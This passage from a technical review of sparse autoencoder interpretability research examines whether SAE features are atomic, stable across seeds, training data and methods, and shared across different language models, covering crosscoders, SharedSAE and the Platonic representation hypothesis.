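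### Do the two papers conflict?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of atomic features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that wide dictionaries with suitable sparsity could come close to a complete list. The two papers' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do.

Leask and colleagues looked for latents in a large dictionary that a small one lacks, while the embedding experiments tested which latents in a small dictionary survive in larger ones. There can be many latents of both kinds. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, 2,974 persist, but they correspond to only about 2% of the latents in the dictionary of 131,072, so the embedding experiments also imply that small dictionaries are very incomplete.

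They also defined a match differently. Leask and colleagues let several latents share a counterpart, and for Gemma Scope they lowered the threshold to 0.4. The embedding experiments required one-to-one matches at 0.7, but even a match under this stricter rule does not show that a latent is atomic. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Matching directions can also hide absorption. The "a" latent at a width of 2,048 pointed mostly in the direction of the "a" latent at 131,072 (with a weight of 0.92), yet it did not fire on three-quarters of the "ab" words.

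The models differ too. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions and a separate activation for each token, while the embedding models use 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions to summarize a whole text. Features may be easier to separate in such summaries.

Sparsity is probably the most important difference. Leask and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, so their widest SAE had hardly more active latents than one a sixteenth its width. They also used an L1 penalty, which Dorrell showed can favor merged features at any width. The atomic theory predicts composite latents like "Einstein" under these conditions. Leask and colleagues' results therefore show that widening a dictionary is not enough to find atomic features, but they don't show whether a wide TopK SAE with more active latents would do better.

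### Artifact or real hierarchy?

Researchers could test this by training TopK SAEs of increasing width on one layer of a language model, with k fixed at a value large enough for every width. If the model has a definite hierarchy, splitting should eventually stop. The parent feature and its children should then appear together, and their directions and activity should recur in larger dictionaries and with new seeds. If the SAE is dividing something with no natural parts, the children should keep splitting, at boundaries that change from run to run. An L1 penalty would spoil the test because it forces parents to split.

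Intervening on the model would settle the question for the base64 latents for digits and letters. If the model has a general base64 feature, removing the part that the two latents' directions share should disrupt its handling of all base64 text. If the model also distinguishes digits from letters, removing the part specific to digits should mainly affect its predictions about digits. Both effects together would mean that the hierarchy is real and that an SAE without the parent latent is missing a feature of the model. If only the shared part mattered, the split into digits and letters would be the artifact.

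Chanin and colleagues ran the part of this test that concerns the parent by removing the S direction from the latent for "short". Their result suggests that the parent's absence is an artifact, at least for spelling. The evidence that parents and children can coexist in one dictionary comes from embedding models, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* names residual streams as a natural next test.

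## Do other objectives, training data and methods find the same features?

SAEs with different widths or sparsities are all trained to reconstruct activations collected from text. A feature that belongs to the model should also appear after larger changes, such as a new training objective, different text or a method that doesn't use an SAE. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they have little in common, because methods with the same bias can agree for that reason alone.

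### Rebuilding the activation or preserving the output

The Apollo post objected that an SAE's loss rewards features of the activations, whether or not the model uses them. An obvious remedy is to change the loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained three types of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 6, all with an L1 penalty:

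- A local SAE learns to rebuild the activation, as usual.
- An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's predictions. Its reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs normally, and the loss measures how much the next-token probabilities change.
- A downstream SAE learns to preserve both the predictions and the activations at later layers.

The loss of the downstream SAE is

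KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ + β/(L − l) × Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here y is the model's original prediction and ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last term compares the activations with and without the SAE at each layer k after the SAE's layer l, in a model with L layers. The weight φ sets the importance of sparsity, and β sets the importance of the later activations. Without the last term, this is the end-to-end loss.

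Braun and colleagues then compared three SAEs that did similar damage to GPT-2's predictions:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE used 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to get the same result, which means much of what it represented had little effect on the model's predictions. Its latents were also more tightly clustered, which suggests that some feature splitting helps reconstruct activations but doesn't help explain how the model uses them.

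But when Braun and colleagues changed the seed, the end-to-end SAE learned quite different directions, while the local and downstream SAEs learned similar ones again. The end-to-end SAE also produced later activations that were far from the original ones, so the model was reaching the same predictions in a different way. A likely reason is that the loss does not increase when an end-to-end latent includes a component that later layers ignore or cancel out. An effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a latent is a feature the model normally uses.

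Many of the downstream SAE's latents had close counterparts in the local SAE, while others had none. Latents that both objectives find are better candidates for features of the model than those that only one finds. But agreement between these two SAEs is weaker evidence than agreement between less similar methods would be, because they have the same kind of encoder and the same sparsity penalty, and the downstream loss includes reconstructing activations just one layer later.

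### The geometry that each SAE assumes

The type of SAE matters as well as its objective. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, studied the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU latent is active when

w · x + b > 0

which is true on one side of a flat boundary. The same holds for JumpReLU. For such a latent to stand for a single concept, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest, which mostly depends on the angle of the activation, so TopK needs concepts that differ in angle.

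An SAE can miss a concept. Suppose a model represents cool, warm and hot weather along one direction v, at strengths 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent is active when w · x + b is above zero. Because 2v is halfway between v and 3v, the value of w · x + b for warm weather is the average of its values for cool and hot weather. If the value is above zero for warm, it must also be above zero for cool or hot. So no ReLU latent can be active on warm weather alone, however wide the dictionary is.

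This doesn't show up in the loss, because one latent along v reconstructs all three kinds of weather perfectly. TopK has the same problem because, apart from the effect of offsets, tripling an activation triples every latent's score, so the same k latents still score highest.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never scored above 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate.

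Whether this counts as a failure depends on the model. In the weather example, the SAE does record that the weather is warm, because the latent's strength is 2. One latent is correct if the model treats temperature as a single quantity, and wrong only if the model treats warm weather as a separate category. The positions of the activations don't show which it does.

Another limitation of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained at least 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. So a k of 32 would be too small for the two largest clusters and far larger than necessary for the smallest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

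Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limitations. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and is active when the activation is close enough to it compared with the other prototypes. The latents' strengths are never negative and add up to 1. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as treating concepts as points instead of directions. A dictionary of points can reconstruct only what lies between them, whereas a dictionary of directions can reconstruct activations of any size within a cone.

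In the weather example, SpaDE could have a latent for warm weather by placing a prototype at 2v. In the experiment with clusters in a plane, it had latents with perfect scores for both kinds of cluster. But it also split one cluster in two, so it has a bias of its own.

These results support the view that the method influences which features researchers find, but they do not show that activations lack a structure of their own. Hindupur and colleagues chose the concepts in advance and studied only mutually exclusive ones, whereas most SAE research assumes that an activation is a sum of several features present at once. The results also help in judging agreement between SAEs. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both rely on flat boundaries, so a latent they share is weaker evidence that a feature belongs to the model than one that SpaDE also finds.

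### Text that the model wrote itself

StefanHex's example of the Wikipedia latent suggests that SAEs should learn misleading features from text that is foreign to the model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid this by training SAEs on text that the model had generated itself, starting from nothing but the marker that begins a document. They compared the results with SAEs trained on three collections of instructions and answers, which differ from the text that the Pythia models learned from. For each collection they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted the latents with a one-to-one match of at least 0.7:

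| Text used to train the SAEs | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Foreign text clearly reduced agreement for the larger model, but only FLAN clearly reduced it for the smaller one. Text generated by the other Pythia model also reduced agreement, from 29.1% to 22.9% for the larger model and from 71.5% to 68.9% for the smaller. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, since instruction datasets also tend to be more repetitive than general text.

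The advantage disappeared when Cho and colleagues used ordinary web text for comparison. Across five models, SAEs trained on a model's own text agreed slightly less than those trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text already covers what these models learned, and that the generated text lacked variety. For example, only 0.4% of the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared as the first token of a text it generated. Each condition had only two seeds, so the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

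Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. SAEs trained on text the model generated had fewer of them in five of seven models. This is some evidence that the choice of training text affects how many latents respond to random tokens, although a latent that is active on almost everything could still track something the model computes.

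All of these comparisons between seeds use the same training text. When the embedding experiments in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* changed the text, many latents had no match. Some loss is inevitable, because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training text. A missing match may therefore only mean that the feature didn't occur in the new text, but a latent that reappears with very different text is good evidence of a feature.

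### How much data an SAE needs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million activations from the same source of text. The SAEs with less data were often nearly as good at preserving the model's predictions and at letting a probe detect a concept from a single latent. Interpretability scores did not consistently rise with more data.

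The latents themselves took longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues counted strict matches with the 500-million SAE by Paulo and Belrose's rule, in which the encoder and decoder vectors must both point to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the table, "same partner" drops the 0.7 requirement. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| SAE type | Activations | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
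| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Ghosh and colleagues interpret the high rates of "same partner" as a sign that an SAE learns recognizable counterparts early and refines their directions later. Their examples suggest another explanation, that both SAEs started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs they describe, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, such as 2,782. That would be extremely unlikely in dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents if the SAEs had started from different weights.

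Much of the agreement on partners could then be left over from the shared starting point, as may have happened with Gemma Scope. Pair 2,782 fits this explanation because its directions are barely similar and its latents respond to different things, one to the word "average" and related mathematical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and code. The shared starting point explains the strict matches less well, because their number rises steeply with more data while the starting point stays the same.

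It is also unclear whether the amount of data or the length of training caused the difference. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an SAE that receives a hundred times as much data as another would then need a hundred times as many steps.

Too little training may explain some of the low agreement that Cho and colleagues found, since they mostly used 100 million tokens and often used lower learning rates for larger models. Agreement between seeds was 52–71% at a learning rate of 0.0002, 13–29% at 0.0001 and about 10% at 0.00006. The SAEs for Gemma 2B are an exception, with about 40% agreement at 0.0003.

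The choice of activations also affects the outcome. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far apart, which favors unusually large ones. The second method gave better interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstructions. A researcher can therefore make latents easier to describe without changing the model or the type of SAE.

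### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These massive activations attract attention from later tokens and often vary little with the content of the text. They can also make a single direction account for most of the variation in a layer. Delisle and Tan found that this share was 97% in GPT-2 and ranged from 70% to 99.9% across ten models.

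This is why the latents whose removal hurt GPT-2 most seldom had a match in another run. For example, let v be the dominant direction and u a direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the activation 100v from two latents that point partly along u:

100v = 70.7 × (v + u)/√2 + 70.7 × (v − u)/√2

The u parts cancel. If a researcher removes one latent to see how much it matters, 50v − 50u remains. The model then receives a large amount of u that was never in the activation, and its predictions get worse. Another run could use a different perpendicular direction in place of u. That run's latents would have a cosine of only 0.5 with those of the first run, so none would match.

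Delisle and Tan tested whether the broken cancellation caused the damage. In four models, they removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside the dominant direction. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly avoided the problem, with 95–100% of their top 50 latents matched in all eight models where they compared types of SAE.

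However, massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Only about 1% of live latents helped reconstruct the dominant direction this way, and the share of latents with a match across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68% after the correction. Massive activations mainly affect which latents researchers choose to study, since researchers often start with those whose removal does the most damage.

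Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the error outside the dominant direction is about 33 times the reported figure. In Qwen-2.5-7B it is about 890 times the reported figure, and SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

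Preparing the data differently can avoid some of this. Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Two research groups can therefore get different features from the same layer because one of them excluded or rescaled a few tokens. In this case, at least, correcting for that difference brings the runs closer together.

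### Neurons as a dictionary that nobody fitted

A more demanding comparison is with the model's own neurons. Each neuron computes a number a and adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Apart from any constant offset, the total contribution of a layer's neurons is exactly

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact and does not depend on the random seed of a second network. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Bricken and colleagues reported that a human rater found their SAE's latents far easier to interpret than neurons.

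The case for returning to neurons rests partly on examining what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" when the prompt concerns either of two largely unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

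In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that some of the best-known hard-to-interpret neurons resulted from flaws in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. In versions with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, the mixing of concepts in InceptionV1 is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

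Suppose an SAE latent points in the same direction as a neuron's output vector and is active on the same inputs. The SAE can't have created that unit, because the neuron exists in the model whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but researchers could still have described the unit incorrectly.

A missing match is weaker evidence, because an SAE could correctly find a feature that doesn't match any single neuron. If three neurons jointly write a feature, in equal parts and perpendicular directions, the feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are similarly spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. The residual stream also contains token embeddings and attention layer outputs,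 so some of its features may not come from neurons at all.

Researchers disagree about how sparse the neurons are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) available to each token in each layer of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. A TopK SAE commonly uses fewer latents, between 32 and 150. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss for Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number needed rose. Arora and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about sparsity, but they were tracing the circuits behind particular behaviors, which may need far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

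Studying neurons removes the need to fit a dictionary, but the choice of text remains a problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers hope to explain unexpected behavior in new situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on the unusual prompts that matter most.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons selected without training a classifier or a dictionary. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This shows that later layers respond to these directions, but steering alone does not show that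 the model normally uses them.

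## Do different models contain the same features?

Universality is harder to test than agreement between seeds because two models don't share an activation space. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions at each layer and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304, so the cosine between a decoder vector from one and a decoder vector from the other is undefined. Even models of the same width can store the same feature in unrelated directions, because training doesn't align their residual streams. Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and pair the latents that are active on the same tokens.

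### Pairing latents by their activity

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention and carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, so their activations can be compared token by token.

The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia latent i, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba latent:

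ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(activity of Pythia latent i, activity of Mamba latent j)

This is semi-matching, so several Pythia latents can share a partner. To see how high the score could reasonably go, they also compared two SAEs on the same model and two Pythia models with different seeds:

| What changes | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
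| The architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score barely more than changing the model seed did. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many possible partners, which may have raised the score slightly. Partners tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba. Individual neurons showed almost no agreement between the two models.

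More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with their partner. Of these, the ones Wang and colleagues inspected were mostly simple, responding to a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. These figures may understate their agreement, because two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most.

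The closest matches are single-token latents, which Heap and colleagues also found in models with random weights. These matches are therefore the weakest evidence that the two models learned the same features.

### Comparing how paired latents are arranged

Two dictionaries might also arrange their latents similarly. If the latents for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, their partners may do so in another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in four steps:

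1. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most.
2. They filtered the pairs. They dropped latents whose five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that shared a partner.
3. They put the remaining decoder vectors into two tables, with the two members of each pair in the same row, and scored how similar the tables were.
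4. They shuffled the pairing and recomputed the score to see what chance would produce.

One score was RSA, applied here to the distances between latents instead of inputs. The other, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each table to its main directions of variation, finds the weighted sums of those directions that correlate best between the two tables, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more permissive because it ignores stretching and skewing as well as rotation.

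Features were most similar across models in the middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Comparing a later layer of two Llama models gave an SVCCA of 0.3. In the first layer of each model, the scores were no better than chance.

Lan and colleagues proposed that the latents of different models are arranged similarly, apart from a rotation. RSA tests this more directly than SVCCA, and its scores are low. With a rank correlation of 0.195, knowing which latents are close together in one model gives only a rough idea of which are close in the other. The arrangements match far more closely if we can stretch and skew them as well as rotate them.

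The researchers then looked at latents that respond to words about one topic. They compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Topic | Pairs (Pythia) | SVCCA (Pythia) | SVCCA, shuffled (Pythia) | RSA (Pythia) | SVCCA (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
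| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Shuffling pairs only within each topic is a stricter control than shuffling them across the whole dictionary. Two models could score higher than a whole-dictionary shuffle just by separating emotions from countries, but to score higher than a within-topic shuffle, they must also arrange the emotions similarly among themselves. Every group in the table passed except countries in the Gemma models, where shuffled pairs scored 0.17.

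### How much the filtering contributes

The filters typically kept about 20% of pairs, and only 7% for the Llama models, so the results describe a selected minority of latents. The filters also raise the scores. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs with different seeds on a small one-layer model, removing latents for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven other randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

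They suggest that latents active on punctuation often hold information about the words before it. A latent active on the exclamation mark after a name could then be paired with one active on the exclamation mark after a word about food. If so, the filter removes bad pairs. But it may also remove latents that really differ between the two dictionaries, and the score can't be used to tell these cases apart.

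Filtering alone can't produce the high scores, because the shuffled comparison uses the same latents. But it does narrow what the scores show. The remaining pairs respond to some of the same words, so the finding is roughly that two models arrange the same words in similar ways. Simple word vectors, which reflect how words are used together in text, already have some of this structure, as the king and queen example shows.

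Lan and colleagues tested whether the agreement could come from the input alone by comparing SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a version whose weights were random apart from the token embeddings. The scores were very low, but only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. These SAEs had trained on only 100 million tokens, and in other comparisons, SAEs trained that briefly also kept only 2–4% of pairs. Poor SAEs, as well as the random weights, may therefore have contributed to the low scores.

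The quality of the SAEs greatly affects how similar their features appear. When the researchers trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-70M with different seeds, SVCCA between matching layers averaged 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models, whose public SAEs were better.

### Crosscoders and features that look specific to one model

Matching separately trained dictionaries adds their disagreements to any difference between the models. Researchers can avoid this by training one dictionary on several models at once. The best-known design is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. For models with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, it computes one shared code z and rebuilds each model's activation from it:

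z = σ(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₘ = Dₘz for each model m

The function σ keeps the code sparse. Each latent has a single strength on a given token but a separate decoder vector for each model. Researchers usually call a latent shared if its decoder vectors have similar lengths, and specific to one model if its vectors for the other models are close to zero.

This can go wrong. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, avoid the L1 penalty because Minder and colleagues had found that it can make shared features look specific to one model. A small calculation shows how. Suppose a feature contributes an amount b to one model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount y of it. The loss for that model is

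(b − y)² + λy

which is smallest at y = b − λ/2, or at zero if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that contributes 1 to the first model and 0.15 to the second gets a reconstruction of 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second. It appears to belong only to the first model, although both have it.

An L1 penalty is also the same for one latent with two decoder vectors as for two latents with one each, so it doesn't favor representing a shared feature with a shared latent. TopK and BatchTopK do, because they limit the number of active latents, and a shared latent counts once where separate latents would count twice. That could cause the opposite problem, merging features that are similar but not the same.

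Another problem with the shared code is that an active latent doesn't show which model activated it. Yu and colleagues studied distillation in which a student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student afterward and the teacher. Distillation changed the student's activations by only 7–12%, so crosscoder training determined the sum of the two student encoders but left their difference near its random starting value. When one version of the student was read through its own encoder alone, the arbitrary part of the result was as large as the meaningful part.

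To address this, they fed the same student's activation into both student encoders. With this method, over 98% of the student's frequently used latents changed in activation frequency by less than 20% after distillation. The two larger teachers had only 42 and 30 unique latents. However, all these models are closely related, so the result is a weak test of universality.

### SharedSAE

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs for image models in 2025. For each batch of training data, only one randomly chosen model's activations are encoded, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code.

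Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, developed this approach for language models. They used four base models of 1–2 billion parameters from different organizations: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The method works as follows:

- The models split text into different tokens, so one may have "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". An alignment program extends each model's window until all four contain the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each window.
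- Each model has its own encoder into a common list of 32,768 latents and its own decoder out of it.
- Half of the time during training, the program scales the four models' codes to equal length and adds them up. The 128 latents with the highest totals become active for every model. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents for all four.
- Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's activation from that model's code and from the codes of the other three.

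When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately for each model. A universal SAE explained 76.0% and a crosscoder 57.4%.

SharedSAE's latents were also active in similar ways across models. The median correlation between a latent's activity in two models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs. It was slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues measured between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds, which is roughly the most that matching separately trained SAEs could achieve.

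Descriptions carried over between models with some loss. In a sample of 100 latents, about 17% had a shared description that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for clarity in at least one model, and these descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models. In another test, a language model described 90 latents separately for each model, and the four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. Ognev and colleagues chose these 90 latents partly because they correlated highly between models, so the result does not describe the whole dictionary.

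The latents' effects on output agreed less. When Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, the lists for two models had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The overlap counted only identical strings, so it missed words with the same meaning. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Even so, they claim only partial agreement in how the models use the latents.

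### Does joint training create the agreement?

SharedSAE's training directly rewards agreement between models. It selects latents jointly, so the same ones are active in every model, and it reconstructs one model's activations from another's code, which rewards encoders for giving a latent the same strength. In shorter runs without this cross-reconstruction, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

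SPARC, an earlier method, shows that agreement under joint selection can be misleading. Its median correlation was 0.94 when the models selected latents together and zero when each selected alone. The drop was partly due to Gemma using only about a quarter of the dictionary that the other models used, a problem the high score did not reveal.

SharedSAE did much better on this test. When each model selected 128 latents independently, all four had an average of 59 in common per token, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those common latents alone explained 73% of the variance.

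But selection alone doesn't undo what the encoders learned together. Suppose one model computes with a direction for bananas, while another has only directions for yellow, sweet and curved. During training, the second model's encoder can learn to add those three and activate the banana latent. The latent would then be active on the same text in both models, although only the first computes with a banana direction. Such agreement shows that a concept can be read from both models, but it doesn't show that both have the feature.

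Models that weren't used to train the dictionary are a better test, since they can't have influenced which latents it contains. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three models, froze the shared latents, and attached the fourth by training only its encoder, decoder and offsets. The attached models reached 97–98% of the explained variance of a separately trained SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, reached 101% when attached to the four-model dictionary.

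The new encoder still learns to fit the existing latents, so the banana problem remains. One comparison method avoids it by training only a decoder for the new model and taking the latents' strengths from a model already in the dictionary. With this method, latents computed entirely from another model explained 80% as much variance in Gemma as a separately trained SAE did.

On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to be used by only one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still seemed specific to one model, 497 were shared, and the rest were used too rarely to count. The researchers also looked at the encoders' output before any selection and found only 24 latents (0.07% of the dictionary) that clearly responded in just one model.

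This shows that a small sample can easily make a shared latent look model-specific. It is weaker evidence that the models have few features of their own. A joint dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a latent that helps reconstruct the activations of four models reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model, so the dictionary may miss unique features.

### A common space for activations

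Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models before training an SAE. They learned a common space of 3,072 dimensions, with a pair of linear maps for each model to carry activations into it and back, and trained one TopK SAE on the activations of four models in that space. On the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). The overlap was just as high for OLMo 2, which they added later without changing the space or the SAE.

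Much of this overlap follows from the alignment. The loss pulls different models' activations for the same text toward the same point, and an SAE usually gives nearby points similar codes.

The result also covers only models that passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and a Llama model, then checked how often the map could pick out the activation for the same text from 4,096 possibilities. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which they rejected. Gemma-3-4B was among the rejected models, but SharedSAE worked with the smaller Gemma-3-1B. A model that fails the linear test may therefore still have the same features, but the fact that only four of nine passed is a reason not to assume that any two models will align.

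### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue for a broader version of universality that does not depend on SAEs. They argue that models represent inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and better trained, even if some learn from images and others from text. They attribute this to the models all learning about the same world. If they are right, an image model and a text model should come to represent the same things as similar.

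Gröger, Wen and Brbić question how much of the convergence is real, because chance agreement on global measures such as CKA can make larger models look more alike. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence on these measures disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbors remained.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues examine convergence between image and text models at larger scale and contest its extent. With a larger test set, nearest-neighbor measures test finer distinctions. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbors of a terrier photograph may be assorted animals, and two models can agree by telling animals from buildings. Among a million, the nearest neighbors are probably other terriers, so the models must make similar distinctions between terriers to agree.

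Even complete convergence in this sense wouldn't settle the dispute about features. Nearest-neighbor measures ignore rotation, as CKA does, so they can't show whether two models share individual directions. Superposition can also lower the raw similarity between models that have the same features.

### The same features, or the same text?

Shared text could explain agreement between models in two ways. First, a network may pass on patterns from its input without having learned them, as networks with random weights do. Agreement of that kind is not evidence of what either model learned in training. Second, two models may learn the same feature because they were trained on similar text. Both models then have the feature, but a model trained on different text might lack it.

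Ognev and colleagues tested SharedSAE on Wikipedia articles instead of the web text they had trained it on. The median correlation between models fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, and they concluded that the sharing comes from the models and not from the shared training text. The test shows that the result doesn't depend on the particular text used to train SharedSAE. But the four language models were all trained on large collections of web text that probably overlap and include Wikipedia, so they may still share features because of that overlap.

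Comparing SharedSAE's baseline with the Mamba experiment suggests that this matters. Two SAEs on the same model agreed about equally well in both studies, but separately trained SAEs on different models did not:

| Best correlation between latents | Wang and colleagues (average) | Ognev and colleagues (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different SAE seeds | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Different models | 0.74 | 0.45 |

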